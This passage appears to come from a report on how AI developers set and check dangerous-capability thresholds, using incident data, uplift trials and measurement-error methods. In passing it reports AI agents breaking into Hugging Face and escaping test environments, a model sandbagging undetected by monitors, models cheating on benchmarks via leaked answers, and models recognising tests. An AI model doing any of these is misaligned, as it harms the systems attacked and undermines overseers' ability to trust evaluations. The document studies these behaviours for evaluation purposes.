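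A developer could use the case to set an upper limit on its cut-off for breaking into well-defended systems, since a cut-off is too high if the research model would have scored below it. One case near the top of the scale cannot show how much lower the cut-off should be, just as doctors could not have chosen between 6.5 and 7.0 mmol/L based on one patient with very high glucose and damaged eyes.

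The case is much less useful for estimating how often such attacks will happen. In a later test, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. The tasks were also unusual, because none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with a solvable task might have had no reason to attack anyone. The 700 agents also can't be counted as 700 separate outcomes, because they were sharing discoveries and following one another's lead.

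The harm was also far below what OpenAI's framework defines as severe. Using near misses to estimate the risk of a disaster requires knowing what share of them turn into disasters, and there are no data on that. The agents were acting without human direction, so the case doesn't show how many criminals would try something similar with a model's help. The case also has almost no bearing on biological weapons.

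Incidents are also easy to miss. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. One team had noticed an agent on a message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders handling a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI discovered the agents' activity through an alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the system was not running on these tests.

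As with the retinal photographs, a company that starts monitoring all its agents will record more incidents even if their behaviour stays the same. A company that monitors its agents less carefully will appear safer. Comparing models or companies therefore requires similar monitoring as well as a common definition of an incident.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it did to avoid detection. With such ratings, researchers could pool cases across companies, as DETECT-2 pooled photographs across countries, but they would also need the number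 of runs without an incident. If one model escaped its test environment in 3 of 10,000 similar runs and a more capable one in 12 of 10,000, a developer would have the first two points on a curve relating capability to escape rate.

### What a clean record can show

As far as anyone knows, no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe on the scale that company policies describe. Surgeons have a simple way to work out how reassuring a record like this is. If an event has probability p on each occasion, the chance of n independent occasions without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

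(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Under the "rule of three", if an event has not occurred in n cases, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For example, if a surgeon has done 100 operations without a death, the true death rate could be as high as 3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for more than 30 cases and reminds surgeons that an operation with no complications so far can still go wrong.

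In the crossword example, the newspaper's limit was one success a year among 100 would-be cheats, or 1%. If all 100 fail in the new chatbot's first year, the upper bound is 3%, or three prizes a year, which is over the limit. The newspaper would need 300 failures, or three years of follow-up, to bring the bound down to 1%, and by then the readers would probably be using a different chatbot.

Counting smaller units does not solve this. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 3 in a billion per conversation, and at that rate another billion conversations would be expected to bring three catastrophes. A year without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a rate of up to about three a year, however many conversations it contained.

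The rule also assumes that the occasions are independent and similar. Suppose that companies have released 40 frontier models without a catastrophe. The simple bound is 3/40, or 7.5% per model, which is already far too high to be reassuring. And the models are closely related, so they may share the same weaknesses. A standard correction for correlated cases divides their number by 1 + (n − 1) × r, where r is the correlation between them. Even with r at only 0.1, 40 models carry about as much information as eight independent ones, and the bound rises to about 31%. If only five of the 40 were capable enough to help cause a catastrophe, the bound would be 45% even if those five were fully independent. (The last two figures use the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for small numbers.)

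A record also applies only to the safeguards in place at the time. Suppose a model's record in ordinary use puts the chance of a serious break-in at no more than 1 in 10,000 per task. If someone stole the model and ran it without its usual instructions, and the risk rose 100-fold as in OpenAI's test, the bound would be 1 in 100. An old record can also overstate the risk if the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

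These bounds are worst cases that still fit the data, and they are poor inputs for a decision formula. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using them to be cautious can backfire, and recommends combining the record with everything else that is known. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. For 40 clean releases, treating every possible rate as equally likely beforehand gives an average estimate of 2.4%, while another common "neutral" starting point gives 1.2%. With a 5% action threshold, a developer would act on the 7.5% upper bound but not on either average.

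A new model's own test results should usually count for more than the lack of recorded incidents with its predecessors, especially if the new model can do things they could not.

### Acting before the harm

One objection to anchoring thresholds to observed outcomes is that developers would have to wait for enough catastrophes to relate evaluation results to harm, when the thresholds are meant to prevent those catastrophes. Effective safeguards make the problem worse because they prevent the outcomes that would show whether a threshold was in the right place. After a year without harm, a developer still can't tell from outcomes alone whether the safeguards were necessary.

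Diabetes researchers solved a similar problem by using a surrogate instead of waiting for patients to go blind. A surrogate is an earlier or milder outcome that stands in for the one people care about. For AI, it could be a novice's success at a harmless laboratory task in a controlled trial, or a near miss such as an agent escaping its test environment.

However, surrogates can fail badly. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. In a randomised trial called CAST, two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by training a model to do worse on a proxy test without making it much less useful to an attacker. A surrogate is a safer guide if changing it also changes the harm, but this is hard to check when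 the harm has never happened.

OpenAI's treatment of its Astra model shows that a company can act on surrogates alone. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but in August 2026 OpenAI said that early evaluations were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. In response, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The company cited both Astra's results and the intrusion when it slowed the scaling of its models, with a two-week pause in one kind of training.

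In cybersecurity, a developer can check its tests against real break-ins that fall well short of a catastrophe. There are few comparable incidents involving biological weapons, so developers have to base those thresholds much more on trials with harmless tasks.

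## Controlled trials of how much AI helps people

Suppose the crossword developer recruits 200 people who have never finished a cryptic puzzle. Everyone gets a dictionary, and a coin toss decides whether each person also gets the new chatbot. After one evening, the developer counts the finished grids in each group. This is an uplift trial. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, but random assignment spreads such differences roughly evenly between the groups, so a large gap in finished grids probably comes from the chatbot.

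Trials involving weapons use a safe proxy task, such as writing a plan for experts to grade or doing ordinary laboratory work. The model may not help at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

### Absolute and relative uplift

Absolute uplift is the difference between the two groups' success rates, and relative uplift is the ratio between them. If 40 of 100 people finish an easy grid with a dictionary and 60 of 100 finish it with the chatbot, the absolute uplift is 20 percentage points and the relative uplift is 1.5. If 2 of 100 finish a hard grid with a dictionary and 6 of 100 finish it with the chatbot, the relative uplift doubles to 3, but the absolute uplift falls to 4 percentage points.

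Ratios based on a tiny baseline are also unstable. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 2.0 on the easy grid and from about 0.6 to 14.5 on the hard one. If one of the two successful dictionary users had failed, the ratio would have been 6 instead of 3, and if both had, it would have been infinite.

A ratio of average scores can mislead in the same way. Before releasing its Beam model, Reflection AI ran a trial with 20 people that compared Beam with Kimi K3, another downloadable model, instead of with the internet alone. The two groups' average scores on a planning task were 0.4 and 6.6, a ratio of more than 16, but the median in both groups was zero, so a handful of participants accounted for the whole difference.

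### Trials of planning

The early trials found little evidence that AI helped. In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 100 people, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students, answered questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. The research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack with or without a 2023 language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the viability of the plans did not differ significantly (p = 0.64). With so few teams, RAND could have detected only a very large effect.

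Such trials were still rare in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed Anthropic as the only one of seven leading companies to have run one, though it apparently left out OpenAI's 2024 trial.

Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with the stronger Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, each with a margin of 11 to 13 points. The relative uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

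Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower figure, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out danger and released the model with stronger safeguards. That caution was justified, because if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same score for Opus 4 would have given an uplift of about 2.9. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would change the average by that much.

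People using later Claude models have done somewhat better in similar trials. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores in a virology trial ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for people using that model. The Mythos Preview group's plans still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. *CB Threat Models*, another summary of the same card, describes a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, in which no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible to carry out.

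The largest planning trial is Amazon's, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026. In it, 527 participants with little relevant training planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only the internet, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model on a second day. The graders did not know who had used the model. Amazon found what it calls material uplift only for radiological weapons. In at least one of the four domains, the results for new plans and revised plans changed significantly in opposite directions, so the model seems to have made some plans worse. Amazon then added radiological safeguards, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

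### Trials of practical work

Plans leave out the practical difficulties of a laboratory. A 2024 pilot with eight people, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), found no uplift from Claude on basic laboratory work. But the participants without Claude did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help.

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone attempted five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory work of making a virus. One group could use the internet but no AI tools, and the other could use both the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI,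 without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff assessing the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was finishing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter of what it would be without AI to AI multiplying it by about 2.6.

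Other results from the trial were more favourable to AI. On the task where it seemed to help most, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it (p = 0.059). People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

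The trial was too small to answer its question because the tasks were much harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they found, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 320 people in each group.

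The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol for recreating a virus as they were with the internet alone. This ratio is hard to interpret without a baseline, since "five times as likely" could describe a rise from 1% to 5% or from 15% to 75%. AISI also found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but measuring how much the model helps would require a trial that compares them with similar novices without AI.

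AISI also commissioned a cybersecurity trial from RAND, described in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, half of them with AI. Few differences were statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical skills. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, so the trial measured the models with some safeguards working. A criminal who could get around the refusals might gain more.

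### Where the uplift cut-offs came from

Most company policies don't define how large a "significant" uplift is, as Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes. Anthropic and Amazon are unusual in having published numbers.

Anthropic attributes its figures of 2.8 and 5 to a "threat analysis", so it tried to connect them to harm, but it did not publish the calculation with the results. It also says it is unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. It used similar limits for written plans even though plans are a much weaker proxy than real work, which makes the test stricter.

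No model could have reached the upper limit in that trial. Anthropic would have considered the added risk significant if uplift reached 5 or the model raised the average score by at least 80 points. But the control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4 and a rise of 75 points. With a control score of 27%, as in the Mythos Preview trial, the highest possible uplift is 3.7. A company that sets a limit as a ratio should check that its test leaves room to exceed it.

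Amazon considers uplift material if a model raises at least one of the graders' ratings by 10% or more of the rating scale. The rise must also be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and it must appear in both new and revised plans. Amazon set this rule in advance, but the 10% threshold does not measure an amount of harm. If AI raised graders' estimate of a plan's chance of success from 2% to 12%, the rise would be the same size as one from 60% to 70%, though the first is a sixfold increase. Amazon's rule for reliability is closer to an outcome, because it compares the plans' estimated chances of success with how often real attempts have succeeded.

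Requiring statistical significance also makes it easier for a model to pass a small trial. If AI doubles success, a trial with 20 people will usually miss the effect, and the developer can report no significant uplift. Drug regulators avoid this problem in "non-inferiority" trials, which test whether a new drug is acceptably close to an old one. The whole confidence interval has to lie within a margin fixed in advance, so a small, imprecise trial fails. Hong and colleagues' main result would just pass this test with a limit of 2.8, because its confidence interval ends at 2.62, but would fail with a limit of 2.

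### From uplift to risk

A simple risk model multiplies four quantities:

added harm per year = attempts × success rate without AI × (relative uplift − 1) × harm per success

Suppose one group a year attempts an attack, 1% of such attempts would succeed without AI, and a success kills 10,000 people. The expected toll without AI is 100 deaths a year. A model with an uplift of 2 doubles that toll, adding 100 deaths a year. The table varies one of these invented numbers at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

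| Input | Middle value | Range | Added deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 1 | 0.1 to 10 | 10 to 1,000 |
| Success rate without AI | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 10 to 1,000 |
| Relative uplift | 2 | 1.2 to 5 | 20 to 400 |
| Deaths per success | 10,000 | 100 to 1 million | 1 to 10,000 |

In this example, the number of deaths adds the most uncertainty to the estimate and uplift adds the least, because its plausible range is the narrowest. A trial that measured uplift perfectly would still leave the estimate uncertain by a factor of thousands. Trials can also narrow the range for the success rate, at least for the steps they include. One of the laboratory trial's researchers wrote that novices' ability without AI had been a major point of disagreement (METR, 2026). Subject experts and professional forecasters had expected about 12% of people without AI to finish the core tasks,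 almost twice the actual figure. Estimates of the number of attempts have to come from intelligence and expert forecasts.

The same formula can turn a limit on harm into a limit on uplift. If attacks were expected to kill 100 people a year before AI, a regulator who would accept 50 more deaths a year should set the uplift limit at 1.5. If attacks were a tenth as frequent, a regulator who would accept the same 50 additional deaths should set it at 6. A fixed limit of 2.8 allows the risk to rise to nearly three times its existing level, however high that level is.

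The formula also assumes that relative uplift is the same in the real world as in the trial. Participants in the laboratory trial had a fully equipped lab, while a real attacker would have to find or build one and might have a 0.1% chance of success. If a later model doubled success in the trial from 6.6% to 13.2%, applying the same ratio would add 0.1 percentage points to the attacker's chances, while applying the absolute uplift would add 6.6 points. Doctors usually apply the ratio, because a drug's relative effect tends to vary less between groups of patients than its absolute effect. But if a model removed the one obstacle no novice could get past, success would rise from almost zero, and a ratio measured on easier tasks would not predict the increase.

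Small gains can multiply when an attack has several steps. If an attack required five independent steps and AI multiplied the chance of completing each by 1.42, the chance of completing all five would be nearly 6 times as high. Gains did not multiply this way in the laboratory trial, where the pooled analysis gave an uplift of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks together. People who succeed at one task are often those who would succeed at the next anyway, and AI cannot help much with a step that most people already manage.

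AI could also increase the number of attempts. In the cybersecurity trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to a mixture of basic skills and the motivation to continue. If AI leads people who would otherwise have given up to start, both the number of attempts and their chance of success rise, but a trial that assigns everyone the same task can measure only the change in their chance of success.

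### Uplift as a surrogate

In medical terms, success on a proxy task is a surrogate endpoint, and it could mislead as the suppression of irregular heartbeats did in the CAST trial. Doctors trust LDL cholesterol as a surrogate because many trials have measured both LDL and heart attacks, and larger reductions in LDL have gone with larger reductions in heart attacks.

Plan scores have no such record. Claude Opus 4 raised plan scores by a factor of 2.5, but in the laboratory trial, where it was among the available models, people with AI were no more likely to finish the core tasks than people without it. That result is too imprecise to show that better plans are useless. Still, every participant in Anthropic's planning trial made critical errors, including those with Opus 4, and if two plans fail at the same essential step, one that scores 63% is no more dangerous than one that scores 25%.

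A surrogate can also barely change when the outcome does. The diabetes drug empagliflozin lowers blood glucose only modestly, but in a 2015 trial it cut deaths from heart disease and stroke by 38%, far more than the change in glucose could explain. Similarly, a model might not improve laboratory skill but still help an attacker find materials or avoid the police, neither of which the laboratory trial covered.

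Researchers could test part of the chain by running the same ten models through a planning trial and a laboratory trial. If the models that improved plans most also improved laboratory work most, researchers could use planning trials, which are cheaper and faster, in place of laboratory trials. They would still have to rely on judgement to link laboratory work to real attacks.

### Why benchmarks and trials disagree

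OpenAI's o3 outscored most virologists on the VCT, but novices who had o3 and similar models in the summer of 2025 did little better in a laboratory than novices without them. The type of task explains much of the difference, because AI helps novices a great deal with the kind of problem that benchmarks contain. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

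The laboratory result may be weaker because practical skill is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including each of the AI models. Another possible reason is that novices use AI badly. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping. In the laboratory, 40% of people with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Using AI more did not seem to help, since heavier users were no more successful on the one task where the researchers could check this.

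The models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as choosing the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most lacked practical skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable approach was 41%, not 21%. Those 29 may have been more capable than the rest, so correct advice would not necessarily have brought everyone to 41%.

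According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial with current models should show much more uplift if bad advice was the main problem, but little change if a lack of practical skill was. Until someone runs it, the 2025 result is weak evidence that today's models are safe.

The Amazon trial is another reason not to treat expert-level answers as proof of uplift. Graders rated the instruction in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level or better, depending on the type of weapon, but the results met the test for material uplift for only one of the four types. People with a search engine may have found much of the same information, or people with the model may not have used its answers well.

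### How much weight the trials can bear

Laboratory trials take much longer than companies usually wait between finishing a model and releasing it. AI companies launched four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. METR would run large trials about twice a year, use them to check what benchmark scores mean, and rely on benchmarks for the models released in between. It considers cost a smaller obstacle than finding capable staff. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than one leading biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap once the participants are in place.

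METR accepts that this schedule suits only companies that can tighten a model's safeguards after release. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so the trial of a downloadable model has to come before release. A 20-person trial like Reflection AI's is too small to provide much reassurance.

The participants also differ from the people developers worry about. Most of those in the laboratory trial were undergraduates, who had four hours of training in how to use AI and 156 hours in the laboratory. Anthropic's threshold at the time was meant for attackers with funding and up to a year to work. More time could help people both with and without AI, so it is hard to say whether the trial overstates or understates uplift, but absolute success rates would probably be higher. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

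Experts may be more dangerous than novices, and trials of novices provide little evidence about how much AI helps experts. METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and nobody has a marking scheme for novel research. For now, decisions about thresholds for expert teams rest on small exercises and graders' opinions.

Safe proxy tasks can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. The laboratory trial simplified some of the work and left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, where an attacker might fail regardless of the AI's advice. But participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and real attackers could use tools that other people had built on top of the models.

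*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done biological laboratory work. It suggests that small trials should aim to describe how people use AI instead of seeking statistical significance. Recording where people get stuck can show which obstacles a model removes, even when almost nobody finishes, but it cannot provide the uplift figure that a numerical cut-off requires.

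Developers also need time to act on a result. METR points out that filters for dangerous requests probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that starts work only after a trial shows high uplift will either delay its release or operate without them. It could instead set one uplift threshold for starting to build safeguards and a higher one by which they must be working.

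## Measurement error and safety margins

A developer that sets one uplift threshold for building safeguards and a higher one for having them ready still has to decide how to treat a result just below either threshold, since repeating the test might give a score just above it. Laboratories and engineers have rules for such cases, and these rules are easy to apply to an AI test as long as chance is the only source of error.

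### Results near a limit

Clinical laboratories separate two kinds of error. Imprecision is the scatter in results when a laboratory measures the same sample repeatedly. Bias is a consistent shift, as when a machine reads 0.1 points too high every time. Suppose a patient's true HbA1c is exactly 6.5%, the diagnostic limit for diabetes, and results scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. Half the results will be above the limit and half below. Averaging four measurements halves the scatter but does not reduce bias.

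Petersen, Jensen and Brandslund (2011), in *Analytical performance, reference values and decision limits*, argue that avoiding bias is even more important for decision limits than for reference intervals, because with a decision limit the number alone determines the diagnosis. If HbA1c in a population averages 5.5% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, 2.3% of people are above a decision limit of 6.5%. A machine that reads 0.1 points too high would put 3.6% above it, so doctors would diagnose over 50% more people. Petersen and colleagues found that guidelines with decision limits hardly ever specified how much bias is tolerable, though such requirements had existed for reference intervals since the 1990s.

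Engineers deal with scatter by adding a guard band, a margin between the specified limit and the working limit used to accept or reject items. The standard guide to the method is JCGM 106, written by a joint committee of international measurement bodies and republished by one of them, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). If an inspector accepts every item that measures within the specified limit, a decision about an item that measures right at that limit has up to a 50% chance of being wrong. Moving the working limit can make either wrong acceptances or wrong rejections rarer, but it makes the other more common.

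Whether the threshold should be above or below the limit depends on what the inspector needs to prove. In the guide's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar's standard error is 2% of the speed, so police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more. A bus company that wanted to be equally sure its drivers were obeying the limit would need readings below about 94 km/h. For readings between 94 and 107 km/h, neither could be 99.9% sure.

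When a laboratory does not know its own scatter well, the band has to be wider. In another of the guide's examples, the limit is 2.00 micrograms per litre for nandrolone, a banned growth promoter that also occurs naturally in some animals. A laboratory that estimated its scatter from only ten samples has to multiply it by 1.83, instead of the usual 1.64, to reach 95% confidence. It therefore treats a sample as suspect at 2.37 or above and then runs a confirmatory test.

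### A margin for a 200-question test

Suppose a developer has a test with 200 questions and treats a score of 50% as the sign that a model has reached a capability threshold. The 200 questions are a sample of all those the developer might have asked. If the model would get a share p of all of them right, its score on n independent questions has a standard error of

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 200, this is about 3.5 percentage points.

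To rule out the capability with 95% one-sided confidence, the developer needs a score of about 44% or lower, which is 1.64 standard errors below the cut-off (50 − 1.64 × 3.5). A model whose true rate was 50% would score that low only about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that the model has passed the cut-off, the developer needs a score above about 56%. Scores between 44% and 56% support neither conclusion at this confidence level. The table gives the corresponding limits for tests of other lengths.

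| Questions | Standard error (points) | Rules out below | Rules in above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 10.7 | 32% | 68% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 38% | 62% |
| 200 | 3.5 | 44% | 56% |
| 800 | 1.8 | 47% | 53% |

Halving the grey zone takes four times as many questions. A result just below a limit, such as the disputed estimate of 1.97 against Anthropic's threshold of doubled AI progress, can rule out that the limit has been crossed only if its error is extremely small.

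A policy can require safeguards unless the developer can rule out the capability, or only once the developer has shown it. A model that scores 50% falls in the grey zone and would get safeguards only under the first rule. The ratio of the harm from omitting needed safeguards to the harm from requiring unneeded ones should decide which rule to use and how much confidence to demand. At 99% confidence, the highest score that rules out the capability falls to about 42%.

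Real tests can be much smaller than 200 questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which Astra broke through 10 of 22 software targets and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol broke through only one. The gap is very unlikely to be luck, but Astra's true success rate on such targets could plausibly be from 27% to 65%.

Large tests can also provide less information than their number of tasks suggests. OpenAI used SRE-Bench to test whether Astra could work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The benchmark's 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. If results on tasks from the same program had a correlation of 0.3, the 262 tasks would provide about as much information as 54 independent ones.

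### Errors that more questions cannot fix

These formulas only cover scatter. JCGM 106 assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant bias it recognises. The biases in an AI test are often larger than the scatter, and some have no known correction.

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The resulting underestimate can be far larger than a guard band. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, an attacker who can recognise a working answer and tries four times will succeed 59% of the time.

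Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that refuses a dangerous question may know the answer. Suppose that out of 200 questions, a model gets 80 right and 80 wrong and refuses 40. Its raw score is 40%, which would rule out the capability. Leaving out refused questions, as SecureBio did when it tested Astra, would give 50%, in the middle of the grey zone. Counting refusals as correct, as OpenAI does on some of its biology tests to get an upper bound, would give 60% and rule the capability in.

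OpenAI also tests a "helpful-only" version of each model, which it trains not to refuse, and reports the higher of the two scores. The helpful-only version sometimes scores lower. On a test of predicting how mutations affect a protein, it scored 0.35 and the ordinary version of Astra scored 0.40, both well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.60.

A model can also improve after the test, when its developer trains it further or customers connect it to better tools, and its successor may be far more capable. OpenAI released its first model at the High level for cybersecurity in February 2026 and placed Astra at the Critical level on September 1. If a company needed more than seven months to prepare safeguards for the Critical level and started only when a model reached the High level, it would not have finished in time.

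Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly on this point, arguing that such recognition might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. In OpenAI's experiments, Astra could deliberately underperform when instructed to, without the company's monitors detecting it. The experiments do not show that Astra would do this unprompted.

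A little deliberate underperformance can make a guard band ineffective. Suppose a model could score 50% on the 200-question test but deliberately misses one in ten of the questions it could have answered correctly. Its expected score falls to 45%, and its chance of scoring 44% or lower rises from about 5% to about 42%.

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR counted the cheating:

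| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR considered none of these estimates robust, but still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its peers. That conclusion may well be right, but it relies on comparison with the reference population and has the weaknesses of such comparisons. OpenAI supplied the benchmark scores and had to approve METR's text, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

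Tests can also become so easy that they no longer separate models. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning effort. A perfect score has almost no scatter, but it cannot show how far past the cut-off a model is. OpenAI also suspects that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the given flaw, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI has retired two older cybersecurity tests because recent models score near the top of both.

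Replacement tests can also have faults. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without knowing how many were correct. A variable name in the test software included the words "single_true", and some early versions of Astra worked out from it that only one protein was correct. OpenAI found the fault by reading the models' transcripts. It could not have found it from the scores alone, since Astra scored zero.

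A developer can add an allowance for suspected biases to the guard band. If it thinks better elicitation could raise a score by up to 10 points, the score below which it can rule out the capability falls from 44% to 34%. Quadrupling the number of questions would raise this limit only to 37%, so the developer would usually gain more from improving its elicitation than from lengthening the test. The developer has to use judgement to set the size of the allowance, since it can't measure the effect of techniques that nobody has tried.

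### Anthropic's compute buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, measured its allowance for later improvement in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. The policy required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute and to leave a sixfold buffer in the tests, so a model that passed would still be below the threshold at the next test.

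These multiples correspond to fairly short periods. Anthropic's current policy gives an example of ordinary progress in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a sixfold increase about ten. If AI progress doubled in speed, the sixfold buffer would last about five months.

Anthropic removed the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer it should require. It replaced the figure with two general requirements. Testers must match the effort that potential adversaries would put into eliciting dangerous abilities, and informally estimate how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic also extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams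 to test often instead of improving their methods.

Anthropic judged the danger to be minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it expected that it might need numerical predictions in future. It has not restored a number in the 2026 versions of the policy. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than any it has already analysed.

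Uncertainty about how large a margin should be is a weak reason for not setting a numerical one, because JCGM 106 calls for a wider guard band when a measurement is less certain. The better reason, described earlier, was that some of the tests could not measure the buffer at all. A rough allowance in each test's own units, such as "10 points for better elicitation", would have avoided this problem, and outsiders could have checked whether later results stayed within it. Informal estimates may be just as careful, but readers cannot tell from them how close to a threshold is too close.

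### Claude Opus 4

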